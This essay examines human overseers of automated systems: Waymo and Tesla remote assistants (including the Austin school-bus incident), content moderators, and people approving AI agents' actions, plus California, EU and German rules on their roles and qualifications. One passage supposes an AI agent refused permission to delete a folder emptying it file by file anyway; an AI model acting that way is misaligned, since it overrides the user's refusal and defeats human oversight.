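# Qualifications, Jurisdiction and Disclosure for the Human Overseers of Autonomous Agents

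## Three settings in which people step into automated decisions

Human oversight of autonomous agents means having people who can respond to, approve, correct or stop an automated system's decisions while it is in use. These systems include driverless cars, the filters that sort social media posts, and AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a computer without a person directing each step. The people who do this work have many job titles, but the general term is overseer. Many overseers work far from the car or post their decisions affect, and the people affected seldom know they are there.

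Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the US Senate commerce committee, held a hearing on self-driving cars on 4 February 2026, mainly to argue for one national safety standard in place of differing state laws. The witnesses were executives from Tesla and the robotaxi company Waymo, the head of the industry's trade association and a law professor, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Hit the Road, Mac* (2026). Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, questioned Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, who said that some of the people who help the company's cars through difficult situations work in the Philippines. Peña added that they "do not remotely drive the vehicles", SFist (2026) reported. Markey replied that "having people overseas influencing American vehicles is a safety issue".

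That exchange raised three questions. The first is whether the helpers are qualified. "We don't know if these people have US driver's licenses", Markey said, as quoted by NDTV. The second is whether the law where the cars drive binds them. In a letter to Waymo the day before the hearing, Markey (2026) had warned that staff abroad may answer to foreign law and not to American rules on cybersecurity and data protection. The third is whether the public should know about them. Markey complained in the letter that companies had published little about these workers, including where they are, and at the hearing Peña did not have an exact breakdown of their locations, according to Carscoops.

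Waymo had already disclosed its use of human helpers in a May 2024 blog post, which compared the arrangement to phoning a friend. Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, wrote in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that the news confirmed some of the helpers are overseas. Koopman argued that if these people are in effect drivers, their qualifications, licences, jurisdiction and accountability all need settling. Miller (2026), who writes a newsletter on transport, considered the news less significant. After the testimony, three people contacted Miller, pleased to have caught Waymo out. Miller replied that everyone should get used to talking about people and automated vehicles as partners.

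Members of Congress from both parties wanted reassurance from the industry, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Senate Commerce Holds Long-Awaited AV Hearing*. On 16 February, Carter (2026), a Republican congressman, urged the Department of Transportation to investigate foreign remote assistance. Of the seven companies that Markey went on to investigate, only Waymo used assistants abroad, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

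The three questions apply beyond cars, to the person who decides whether a post stays up and to whoever presses "approve" before an AI agent deletes a folder. But the work differs a good deal between settings, and an answer that suits one may make no sense in another.

### The vocabulary of driving automation

The standard terms for driverless cars come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a voluntary document from an association of engineers. The "dynamic driving task" that Peña mentioned at the hearing is the moment-to-moment work of steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road and reacting to it. An automated driving system is the hardware and software that can do all of this on a sustained basis.

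Automated driving systems come in three levels. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over when the system signals. A Level 4 system does not need anyone to take over to keep it safe, but it works only within set limits, such as one part of a city or good weather. Level 5 has no such limits. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard that defines these levels, explains that a Level 5 feature can reach any destination, while a Level 4 vehicle that nobody can drive by hand cannot reach every destination. Waymo classes its system as Level 4.

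When a trip cannot or should not continue, a Level 4 system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself, meaning a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash. According to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), if one of Aurora's driverless trucks requests help and nobody responds, it makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. SAE International also counts a stop in the vehicle's current path of travel as a minimal risk condition, although a vehicle stopped in a lane may obstruct other road users.

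### A robotaxi sends a question

A remote assistant is a person who gives a driverless vehicle information or advice from another location but does not steer, brake or accelerate. Someone who does any of those last three things remotely is a remote driver, and the law may treat the two roles differently. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, described the remote assistance routine in the company's reply to Markey.

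The car's software sends a request when it meets an ambiguous scene, sometimes even when it could confidently go on alone. A dispatch system then matches the request with a free assistant who holds Waymo's internal certificate for that type of question. Between requests, assistants wait in a pool rather than watching particular cars. About 70 are on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). An assistant may check whether a passenger has left the cabin dirty or suggest a path around an obstacle. The answer arrives within seconds, and nearly all of that time is spent looking and deciding, since the signal takes only 150 to 250 milliseconds each way. Meanwhile the car keeps driving or waiting under its own control, and in the vast majority of cases, McNamara wrote, the software settles the matter before the assistant replies.

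The assistant's view depends on the company's tools. In one of SAE International's examples, a car stops for an object that seems too large to drive over, and the assistant looks through the car's cameras, recognises an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. The robotaxi company Zoox shows its staff what the system detects, including sound, and its planned next actions.

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal body that investigates transport accidents, describes a case in Austin, Texas, in which a remote assistant gave a wrong answer. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo approached a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Its software then sent remote assistance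 the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car set off again and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, which is illegal in Texas. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the stop, and nobody was hurt.

These findings are preliminary, and the NTSB has given no reason for the mistake. The assistant was in Michigan, so the error had nothing to do with the Philippines. The safeguard Waymo stresses most, that the software may reject an assistant's advice, did not help, perhaps because the advice was a yes-or-no answer rather than a path. A car can check a suggested path against its sensor data, and Waymo says its cars refuse unsafe ones. A yes-or-no answer about a fact is harder to check when the software sent the question because it had not settled that fact itself.

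Harder events are escalated, meaning they are passed to someone with more skill or authority. At Waymo, a more senior group called the Event Response Team, which works only in the United States, deals with collisions, police and towing. When a Waymo car struck a student in Santa Monica in January 2026, a remote assistant in Novi called 911 and later gave the car directions to the curb, according to the NTSB. The student reported minor injuries.

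An assistant at Waymo can change the information the software works from and the path it considers. A specially trained member of the response team could also use a tool to prompt a stopped car forward at 2 mph to get it out of a fast lane, but by February 2026 nobody had used the tool outside training. Tesla gives its staff more control, and according to its reply to Markey, they may, as a last resort, directly drive a car that is stationary or nearly so at up to 10 mph.

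Tesla and Aurora employ their assistants directly, while Waymo supervises its assistants in the Philippines through outside vendors. Whoever the employer is, a mistake can affect people who never ordered a ride. The car that passed the school bus had no passenger, and the people in danger were children on the pavement. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reported that after a mass shooting in Austin, a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to the scene, and a local police officer got in and drove the car out of the way without help from a remote assistant.

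### A post goes to a reviewer

Content moderation also relies on people when software can't decide with enough confidence, though the decision is less urgent than when a vehicle is stopped in traffic. Suppose someone posts a joke built around a word that is a slur in one country and harmless in another. A program called a classifier scores the post based on how likely it is to break a given rule. Platforms commonly set two thresholds. The software automatically removes posts that score above the higher one and leaves up posts that score below the lower one. The joke scores between them, so it joins a queue for human review. A complaint from another user can also put it in that queue.

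The first reviewer opens the post and sees the text or image, the rule it may have broken, some context, such as the comment it replies to, and sometimes a machine translation. The post might have waited for minutes or days, depending on how urgent the platform thinks the category is. The reviewer spends little time on it, often less than a minute, because the employer counts decisions per hour. The employer also audits a sample of those decisions for accuracy. The choices are fixed in advance. The reviewer can leave the post up, take it down, restrict who sees it, put a warning on it, or pass it on.

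Our reviewer does not know the word and passes the case to someone who speaks the language or knows the country, or to a policy specialist if the problem is the rule rather than the word. These people get more time and usually more information, such as the account's earlier posts. A first reviewer decides about one post, but a policy specialist may write the guidance that every reviewer follows when the word appears again. The decisions can also be used to train the classifier, which spreads any misreading to posts that no person will review.

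First reviewers often work for an outsourcing contractor, frequently in a different country from the person who wrote the post. Policy specialists more often work directly for the platform. If the reviewer wrongly removes the joke, its author loses the post and perhaps the account. If the word was a threat and the reviewer leaves it up, the harm falls on the person it was aimed at. A robotaxi that gets no answer from its assistant can pull over and stop, but content moderation has no equivalent, because leaving the post up while someone considers it can also harm people.

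### An AI agent waits for consent

In the third arrangement, human-in-the-loop approval, an AI agent must wait for a person's consent before it takes certain actions, whereas a Waymo can often resolve its question without the assistant. For example, someone might tell a coding agent to tidy up an old project. The agent reads the files, which its settings allow without asking, and finds a folder that looks unused. Deleting a folder requires permission, so the software around the agent halts the task and puts a request on the screen.

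The request shows the action, often with a line or two from the agent explaining its purpose. How well a person can judge the request depends on the action. A request to send a payment can show the recipient and the amount, and most adults can judge whether those are right. A request to run a command shows a line of code, which nearly everyone except programmers would find opaque. A request to delete a folder may show its name but not its contents, which are what the person needs to check.

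There is usually no deadline. The agent waits until the person answers, so any pressure to hurry comes from the person's own wish to see the job finished. The person can approve the action, refuse it, or refuse and explain what to do differently. Many products also let the person give the agent standing permission to repeat that kind of action without asking again. This is convenient, but one click may then approve a hundred later actions that the person has not seen.

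In the simplest setting, the overseer is the user, who isn't employed to do the job. The user is also the first to suffer from a bad approval, such as one that deletes a thesis or sends a payment to the wrong account. In a company, the deployer, which is the organisation that puts the agent to use, may assign an employee to approve refunds or changes to a shared database. A mistake then affects customers who don't know that an agent was involved.

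### The settings side by side

| | Robotaxi | Content moderation | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who starts the contact** | The driving software, when a scene is ambiguous | A classifier's score or a user's complaint; after that, a reviewer who escalates | The software around the agent, when an action needs permission |
| **What the person sees** | Camera views and a specific question | The post, the suspected rule and some context; a specialist sees more | The proposed command, payment or deletion, often with the agent's explanation |
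| **How long they have** | Seconds | Often under a minute; longer for a specialist | Usually no limit, but the task stands still |
| **What they can change** | The facts or path the software considers; at Tesla, also low-speed driving as a last resort | Whether the post stays up and who sees it; a policy specialist can change the guidance | Whether the action happens, and whether the agent must ask next time |
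| **Who employs them** | The vehicle company or a vendor | Often a contractor; the platform for many specialists | Often nobody, because the overseer is the user; otherwise the deployer |
| **Who bears the harm** | Passengers and other road users | The author of the post, or the people it targets | The user first, then anyone whose money or data the action touches |

The settings differ most in the last two rows. Remote assistants and moderators are paid staff, and the people affected by their decisions never meet them, did not choose them and cannot tell a careful one from a careless one. It therefore makes sense to ask whether someone else should check their competence, and whether anyone should tell the public where they work. An agent's overseer is often the person who gave it the task and who will bear the loss from a mistake. Nobody needs to tell that user that the overseer exists,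 and it would be strange to require a licence for approving payments from one's own bank account.

The distinction holds only as long as the consequences fall on the user alone. A freelance bookkeeper who lets an agent file a client's tax return approves the filing on the client's behalf, possibly from another country. The client may know as little about that approval as the children in Austin knew about the assistant in Michigan.

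## When an overseer advises, approves or takes control

An overseer advises by supplying a fact or suggestion that the system then uses or ignores, as the assistant in Michigan did by answering a question. An overseer approves when the system has an action ready and will not take it until the person agrees, as when the bookkeeper gives permission. An overseer takes control by carrying out all or part of the action personally. A Tesla operator, for example, can move the car as a last resort.

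One job can include advising, approving and taking control. Tesla's remote staff can advise a car, change its path or nudge it forwards or backwards, yet the company calls them all "remote assistance operators". At May Mobility, a driverless-vehicle company in Ann Arbor, Michigan, approval is a large part of the work. The company told Senator Ed Markey that when a car proposes something outside its pre-approved behaviour, a person can accept the proposal or suggest something else.

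Legal duties depend on these roles. Drivers owe other road users a duty of care, which means they must drive as carefully as a reasonable person would. If they don't, an injured person can sue them for negligence, and usually their employer too. If nobody was driving, the injured person may have to prove that the car was defective, which Koopman, in *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, says is more expensive, more difficult and more likely to fail. Koopman, who is not a lawyer, overstates the contrast by calling companies immune to negligence claims. People can also sue a company for careless design or supervision. But it is much easier to show that someone ran a red light than to find the fault in a machine-learning system.

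### California's line between assistant and driver

California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted legal definitions of the two remote roles in 2026. Section 227.02 of its *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines a remote driver as a person outside the driver's seat who performs "part or all of the dynamic driving task" in real time, or who brings the car to a safe stop when the system fails. The examples include braking, steering, accelerating and changing gear.

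A remote assistant also sits outside the driver's seat, but gives the car information or advice so that it can continue its trip when it meets a situation it cannot manage. The assistant can also give the car new goals or tasks, or alert it that it needs to stop safely. The definition expressly excludes remote driving. Each role has its own licence and training rules.

Anyone who performs any part of the driving task remotely in real time is therefore a remote driver, however briefly or slowly the car moves. A Tesla operator who drove a stranded car ten metres along a California street at 5 mph would be a remote driver, whatever their job title. Sending a car to a different address is not driving, because the definition of the driving task excludes trip planning and the choice of destinations. Waymo's unused tool for prompting a stopped car forward at 2 mph is harder to classify, because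 the person decides when the car moves but the software carries out the move at a fixed steering angle.

A bigger difficulty is that the driving task includes more than working the controls. California's definition also lists planning manoeuvres and watching the road through "object and event detection, recognition, classification". On a literal reading, anyone who tells a waiting car whether the vehicle in front is a school bus is classifying an object in real time, and is therefore a remote driver. Most of an assistant's useful advice helps the car recognise something, so this reading would leave very few people in the assistant category. SAE International's standard also counts recognition as part of driving, yet it treats the person who identifies an empty bag on the road as an assistant.

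The wording of an answer like that isn't enough to tell whether it is advice or driving. Waymo's case depends on how the car uses the answer.

### Waymo's argument that its assistants do not drive

In Waymo's reply to Markey, McNamara gave three reasons why the company's assistants are not drivers.

1. The car drives throughout. The automated system is "responsible for all real-time driving tasks and decision-making", including avoiding collisions.
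2. The person only advises, and only on request.
3. The car may reject the advice. Waymo checks this function with every software release. McNamara pointed to a video in which a car put off following a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it.

The conclusion also requires that a driver be someone who performs the driving task, and that supplying information for the task not count as performing it. McNamara did not state this premise.

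Markey had compared the assistants to aircraft dispatchers. McNamara, a former navy pilot, rejected the comparison because dispatchers follow a flight from start to finish. But Aurora's Interiano made a similar comparison, between the company's assistants and the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers without driving the trucks.

Waymo also relies on an outside audit. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD spent several days at one of Waymo's remote assistance sites and checked, among other things, whether staff there were assisting or driving. It found that Waymo followed the best practice of the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium. The audit is useful evidence that Waymo's staff do what the company describes, but weaker evidence about where the law should draw the line between assistance and driving, because the consortium consists of companies in the industry, and Aurora says it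 led the work on the definitions.

### The school bus on East Oltorf Street

The Austin case is a good test of these premises because the person gave a wrong answer and the car then broke the law. East Oltorf Street has two through-lanes in each direction and no barrier between the directions. The bus had stopped in the right westbound lane at about 7:55 a.m., and the eastbound Waymo stopped for it. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it, according to the NTSB, and a fourth went by before the assistant in Novi wrongly answered "No" to the Waymo's prompt. The Waymo then drove past the bus, and the car behind it followed.

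Shepardson (2026) reported in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* that the passing cars prompted the question, but the NTSB gives only the order of events. Visibility on the street was good, in clear weather and daylight. The NTSB does not say what the assistant could see on the screen.

Waymo's first two premises are fairly well supported. The car did all the steering and accelerating, and the assistant responded only when the software sent a question. The third premise is less reassuring, because the car cannot easily check a yes-or-no answer.

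Still, the order of events does not prove that the answer made the car move. Waymo's cars had been passing stopped school buses for months, and the company had traced the problem to its own software. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, Waymo explained that its cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release in August 2025 changed how the system predicts what other road users will do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and set off again. Waymo knew of 12 citations from this fault, and the filing does not mention remote assistance.

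Waymo had installed a fix in all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November 2025, eight weeks before the incident on East Oltorf Street. NHTSA is still investigating whether the fix worked. It opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026 because most of the school bus violations it had identified came after the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reported Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March. If the software was still faulty in January, the car might have driven past the bus even if the answer had been "Yes".

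The NTSB has yet to determine a probable cause. It has since added another Austin incident, from 25 March, to the investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* (2026). In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, and its recommendations will not be binding. For now, it seems most likely that the answer led the car to leave, because the car had stopped correctly and left only after the reply, but the investigators may find otherwise.

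### Can one answer make someone a driver?

At the Senate hearing, Waymo described an assistant's guidance as "just one additional input". Koopman replied that an accelerator pedal is also just one input. In a modern car, a computer combines the pedal's position with other data to calculate how much force to send to the wheels, but the person pressing the pedal is still the driver.

Koopman develops the point with a thought experiment about a tram-like vehicle that steers itself along a fixed path, so the only decision left is whether to stop or go at traffic lights. A person on board with an accelerator and a brake is plainly the driver, and is still the driver after moving to a remote centre with the same pedals. Koopman then changes the setup in steps. First, two buttons marked "stop" and "go" replace the pedals. Then software handles most of the lights and contacts the person only when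 it cannot tell whether a light is red or green. Next, the person's answer goes into a machine-learning system that has learned to move off when the answer is green. Finally, the person's job title changes to "remote assistant".

The technology doesn't change at the last step, but the company now says nobody is driving. Koopman doesn't see an earlier step at which the person obviously stopped being a driver either.

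In January 2024, a remote operator gave a Waymo robotaxi in San Francisco a wrong command, and the car ran a red light. A moped rider, presumably reacting to the car, fell and slid, though nobody reported an injury. In *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, Koopman asks whether anyone would have sued the remote operator if the rider had been hurt. The person who decides to enter a junction on red is normally the driver, who gets the blame.

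The companies can reply that the imaginary software in Koopman's tram example has learned to obey the button, whereas a robotaxi keeps checking the scene for itself. Zoox told Markey that its car would not act on guidance that conflicted with reality, even if an assistant's picture were out of date. Waymo made a similar point in its NHTSA filing, saying that the sensors that detect people and help avoid collisions were working normally while its cars passed the school buses. On this view, a bad answer may lead the car to break a traffic rule, but it will not make the car drive into a child it can see. Giving an answer does differ from pressing an accelerator in this way. But the car's own checks are less reassuring at a school bus, where the law makes everyone stop because a child may run out from behind the bus too late for any car to brake.

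The thought experiment also has a weakness, because small steps can connect two different things. The lack of an obvious dividing point therefore does not prove that the first job and the last are the same. A decisive input also does not always make someone a driver. A passenger who says "it's clear on my side" when it isn't, or a road worker who waves a car into oncoming traffic, may share the blame for a crash even though neither was driving.

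In *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, Koopman proposes to stop arguing about the word "driver" and divide the work into six roles: operating, supervising, deciding, responding to incidents, standing by and maintaining. A supervisor has to notice danger without prompting. A "decider", such as the assistant in Novi, only has to respond when the system requests a decision or an approval, but must take reasonable care over that response.

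The decider role is more convincing than Koopman's earlier suggestion that a Waymo waiting for an answer drops to Level 2, where a person must supervise the car constantly. An assistant who sees one scene for a few seconds is not supervising a journey. The role also removes the unstated premise of Waymo's argument, that assistants who aren't drivers have no responsibility for safety. California's definitions don't include a decider, so a person who approves a car's proposed manoeuvre must be classed as either an "assistant" or a "driver".

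### When a human decision counts as human

Data protection law involves a similar problem in reverse, that of determining how much a person must contribute before a decision no longer counts as automated.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. A company that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 22 does not apply if an employee really made the decision.

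Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities revised in 2018, a company cannot escape the rule by having someone click "confirm" on every refusal. Human involvement has to be more than a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. An employee who routinely applies the machine's result without any actual influence on it does not count.

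The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023 in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor credit score from SCHUFA, a German scoring company, and the applicant wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated it. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. If SCHUFA had won, the applicant would have struggled to get an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have counted as making a decision and the bank could not explain the score.

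SCHUFA's defence closely resembles Waymo's third premise, with the roles of human and machine reversed. In both cases one party supplies advice and another is formally free to reject it. The court gave more weight to what the bank did in practice than to its freedom to do otherwise. The ruling has no legal bearing on robotaxis, but applying the same approach to them would mean asking how often the cars reject an assistant's answer. Markey asked for a similar figure, the proportion of sessions in which a person's input changed the car's driving plan. Waymo declined to provide it, calling the data a trade secret.

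California has turned the idea of meaningful involvement into a checklist. The state's privacy regulator has rules on automated decisions about matters such as loans, housing and jobs, and businesses that already use such systems have until January 2027 to comply. The rules cover technology that replaces human decision-making, or substantially replaces it, which means that the business uses the output without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must meet all of these conditions:

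- They know how to interpret the system's output and use it to make the decision.
- They review and analyse the output, along with any other information relevant to the decision.
- They have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

If the reviewer fails to meet any one of these requirements, the business must tell people about the technology before using it on them and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. The EU AI Act sets separate oversight duties for high-risk systems.

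### Opposite reasons to describe the same work

A vehicle company has an incentive to make the person's role sound minor. If the human assistant only advises, an injured person has no human driver to accuse of carelessness, and the company has a better case for using staff abroad. Banks and employers have the opposite incentive, because Article 22 and California's rules on automated decisions don't cover decisions that a human really made.

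An overseer who advises and one who decides may do much the same work. A bank employee might look at a score for 30 seconds and click "refuse", and a remote assistant might look at a street for 30 seconds and click "No". The bank would like to call its employee the decision-maker, while the vehicle company would like to call its assistant a source of information. By Waymo's own account, the car makes the final decision, so Waymo's assistants would probably fail the last condition on California's privacy checklist. If the bank's employee had as little authority, the bank would have to treat its refusals as automated.

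Each company can choose the facts that suit it without lying. Incentives can also change after an accident, when a vehicle company may prefer to blame a person rather than admit a defect in its software. Koopman warns against blaming every crash on "semi-disposable remote assistants", especially those who live outside the jurisdiction where the crash happened. Job titles and company statements are therefore poor evidence of what an overseer does. Logs are better evidence, and Waymo says it records every interaction between an assistant and a car.

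### A test for all three settings

A more reliable test has two parts: whether the outcome would have differed if the person had answered otherwise, and whether the system could have refused the answer. The first part follows Koopman, who argues that if a person's response changes what the system does, they had a part in the result, and that if no response could change it, asking was a waste of time. The second part accounts for Waymo's third premise. But the system must be able to refuse in practice, so it needs some independent way of detecting that an answer is wrong.

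In Austin, the answer to the first part is probably yes, depending on what the NTSB finds about the software. The answer to the second is doubtful, so the assistant's "No" was closer to a decision than to advice. If the assistant had instead drawn a path through a cyclist, the car could have detected the cyclist and waited, so the suggestion would have been advice.

A content moderator usually passes both parts easily. The software removes the post if the moderator clicks "remove" and leaves it up if the moderator clicks "keep". The moderator therefore makes the decision, even if the contract describes the job as support for an automated system. That would change if a classifier took the post down again an hour after the moderator had cleared it.

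The user of an AI agent controls the outcome only if the software respects a refusal. For example, the user has control if the agent stops when refused permission to delete a folder. The refusal achieves nothing if the agent can still empty the folder file by file using commands that need no permission. When the user grants standing permission, that is their only real decision.

An overseer's record over many cases matters as well as their power to intervene in one. A bank employee may have full authority to overrule a score but never have used it in 10,000 applications. An objection from the employee would have changed any one of the refusals, but the European guidelines would treat this routine as automated.

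The test also helps determine how far the duty extends. If the car passed the bus because the assistant answered "No", the assistant should be responsible for how carefully they looked at the bus, and Waymo for the training, the screen and the decision to let the car act on a single reply. The assistant did not control how fast the car pulled away or whether it sent the question.

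## Competence standards for people who assist driverless vehicles

To answer the school bus question correctly, the assistant in Novi had to know what flashing red lights and a stop arm mean, recognise them on a screen and realise that the car might act on the reply. Each of these abilities needs its own kind of test, and a state or a company can test for some of them before it lets anyone answer live requests.

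- Knowledge of the task mostly means the rules of the road. A written exam can test it.
- Knowledge of the system means understanding what the car can detect, what it does with an answer and when to escalate. The company usually has to teach this, because few outsiders know the system well enough.
- Knowledge of the place covers local traffic law, signs and road layouts.
- Fitness for duty includes eyesight, sobriety and alertness. An occasional eye test is enough, but a person can become too tired to work in the course of one shift.
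- A clean record is not a skill, but it is evidence of how someone behaved on the road when no examiner was watching.

A person could meet all five requirements and still struggle to make out a street through a car's cameras. Only a practical test on the screens used for the job would reveal that.

The United States has no federal competence standard for remote assistants. Senator Edward J. Markey has promised a bill that would set one, according to his office. For now the rules come from the states, and California's are detailed enough to go through clause by clause.

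### California's permit for remote drivers

California adopted its current rules on 28 April 2026 and is phasing some of them in, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Section 227.38 deals with remote drivers. Each of them needs an individual permit from the DMV, and the company must give the department the person's full name, licence number and place of issue. An applicant must have:

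- a valid licence for the type of vehicle, held without a break for the past three years
- no more than one violation point, which the state records for certain offences and crashes
- no crash in which the applicant was at fault and someone was hurt or killed
- no conviction for driving under the influence of drink or drugs in the past ten years, and no licence suspension for it.

The wording leaves it unclear how many years the crash condition covers. The company must also enrol each remote driver in a state programme that alerts employers to changes in a driving record, and remove anyone who stops qualifying.

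These conditions copy the ones for test drivers, who sit behind the wheel of a self-driving car during trials and take over when it fails. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* justifies this by saying that remote drivers and test drivers both perform part of the driving task. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, found this comparison unsatisfactory in its comments on the draft rules. A test driver can feel the car brake and glance over a shoulder, while a remote driver has only a slightly delayed video picture.

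The DMV also copied only half of the test driver's requirements for remote drivers. Test drivers must take a defensive driving course that includes practice in recovering from hazards, but Section 227.38 doesn't require one for remote drivers. Their training must cover the automated system, the escalation process and the remote driving tools, and the company must test them on all of these before certifying them for a particular task. A good company will teach hazard recovery anyway, but someone who drives through a video link can legally qualify with less driving instruction than someone sitting in the car.

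On fatigue, the company must describe how it assesses the risk and how it will reduce it. Remote drivers of heavy vehicles must also obey the working-hours limits for truck drivers and join a drug and alcohol testing programme. Remote drivers of ordinary cars have no hours limit. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators, contrasts this with the rule for taxi and ride-hailing drivers, who may not drive for more than 12 hours in any 24 without a six-hour break. (The same briefing tells legislators that remote drivers may have no points on their licence. The regulation allows one.)

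### What a remote assistant needs in California

The requirements for remote assistants, in section 227.40, are much shorter. An assistant must hold a valid driving licence, work for the company as an employee, contractor or designee, and be trained and certified for every type of request the company assigns them. The DMV accepts foreign licences, which affects where companies can place their staff.

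The section does not require a permit or a minimum number of years with a licence, and it sets no limit on points. Someone who passed a driving test last week could start training today, and so could someone with a drink-driving conviction from four years ago, as long as their licence is valid again. Someone with the same conviction would have to wait another six years to become a remote driver. The section also has no equivalent of the fatigue clause for remote drivers, and it does not require drug testing, even for people who assist heavy trucks.

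The most useful part of these standards is separate certification for each type of request. An assistant who has passed the test for checking whether a passenger left a bag behind is not allowed to answer a question about a school bus until they have passed the test for that too. The tests must be good enough to show whether the person is ready for those requests. They are much closer to the real work than a driving test is.

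But the company writes the course, sets the pass mark and grades the candidates. It gives the DMV a description of the training when it applies for a driverless permit, and has ten business days to report any material change to the course. The regulation does not set a syllabus, minimum hours or a pass rate, so a company with an easy test could comply fully. The company must keep a list of which assistants hold which certificates, along with their licence numbers, but it does not have to send the DMV their names. The Assembly briefing is also wrong on this point, perhaps because an earlier draft did require companies to send the names.

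The draft that the California DMV published in April 2025 would have required every remote assistant to obtain a permit. SFMTA supported the idea and also wanted assistants to be available to police officers investigating a crash. The industry objected, and the DMV gave two reasons for dropping the requirement. First, a permit exists mainly to let the department monitor a person's driving record, and assistants do not drive. Second, because assistants "may frequently enter or leave a manufacturer's employment", individual permits would burden the companies.

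High turnover makes permits more expensive, but it also makes them more useful, which weakens the second reason. A company hiring an assistant may not know that a competitor dismissed the same person for carelessness, but it could find out from a register.

The first reason depends on how much power an assistant has. Under the same section, every assistant must be able to immobilise the car and bring it to a controlled stop in its current path, which may be a live traffic lane. Assistants must also be able to help emergency officials move a car. The software presumably does the steering and braking, so none of this has to count as driving. But someone who can stop a car in the middle of a freeway has enough power over it to justify a basic record check, which a company could do without involving the DMV.

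Sections 227.38 and 227.40 are part of the rules on testing, but Section 228.06 of California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* extends both to companies with deployed vehicles. People who assist a robotaxi carrying paying passengers therefore have to meet the same standard as those who assist a test vehicle.

### Germany's remote drivers and technical supervisors

Germany regulates remote driving in more detail. Its ordinance, the *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2025), came into force on 1 December 2025 for a five-year trial, according to CMS's *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren*. A remote driver counts as the driver of the vehicle while they control it or ought to be controlling it.

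Under section 10, the person must be at least 21 and have held a licence from the EU, the European Economic Area or Switzerland for three years. They must also be an employee of the vehicle's keeper (the person or company that runs it), so the keeper cannot hand the work to an outside contractor, which California allows.

The keeper has to train the driver in at least 11 topics. Some would appear in any driving course, such as safety checks before departure. Others address what is peculiar to driving through a screen:

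- what causes latency, what its effects are and how to compensate for it
- how the video link works and how it can go wrong
- cybersickness, the nausea that a moving picture can cause when the body is still
- how workload affects a person's awareness of the situation
- driving in the light, weather and traffic that the person will meet in the actual job.

The last topic is the closest to a test of place, and California has nothing comparable for either role. However, under section 10 the driver counts as capable after taking part in the training, and the section does not mention an exam. California's regulation leaves most of the syllabus to the company but requires an assessment. Combining the two approaches would be better than using either alone.

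Germany is also stricter about health. A remote driver must meet the physical and mental standard for a licence to carry passengers, and must not have lost 60% or more of their hearing in either ear. The eyesight rule suits the work well, because it requires the driver to be able to make out the relevant information on the control station's screen. Anyone with more than three points on the German register is automatically unfit to drive remotely, although Germans lose their ordinary licence only at eight points.

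The keeper gives the authorities the drivers' names, with proof of employment and training, and confirms that everyone meets the other conditions. The authorities do not issue a permit to each person. If a keeper uses someone who does not qualify, the business bears the penalty, because the authority must withdraw its approval for the area where the vehicle operates.

Little research exists on the skills remote drivers need. The German government evidently knows this, since its ordinance requires each keeper to fund an independent study of how remote driving affects traffic and the drivers, and of whether the ordinance's requirements are appropriate. The final reports are due three years after a vehicle's registration, so the first cannot be due before the end of 2028. Until then, the three points, the 60% hearing limit and the minimum age are informed guesses.

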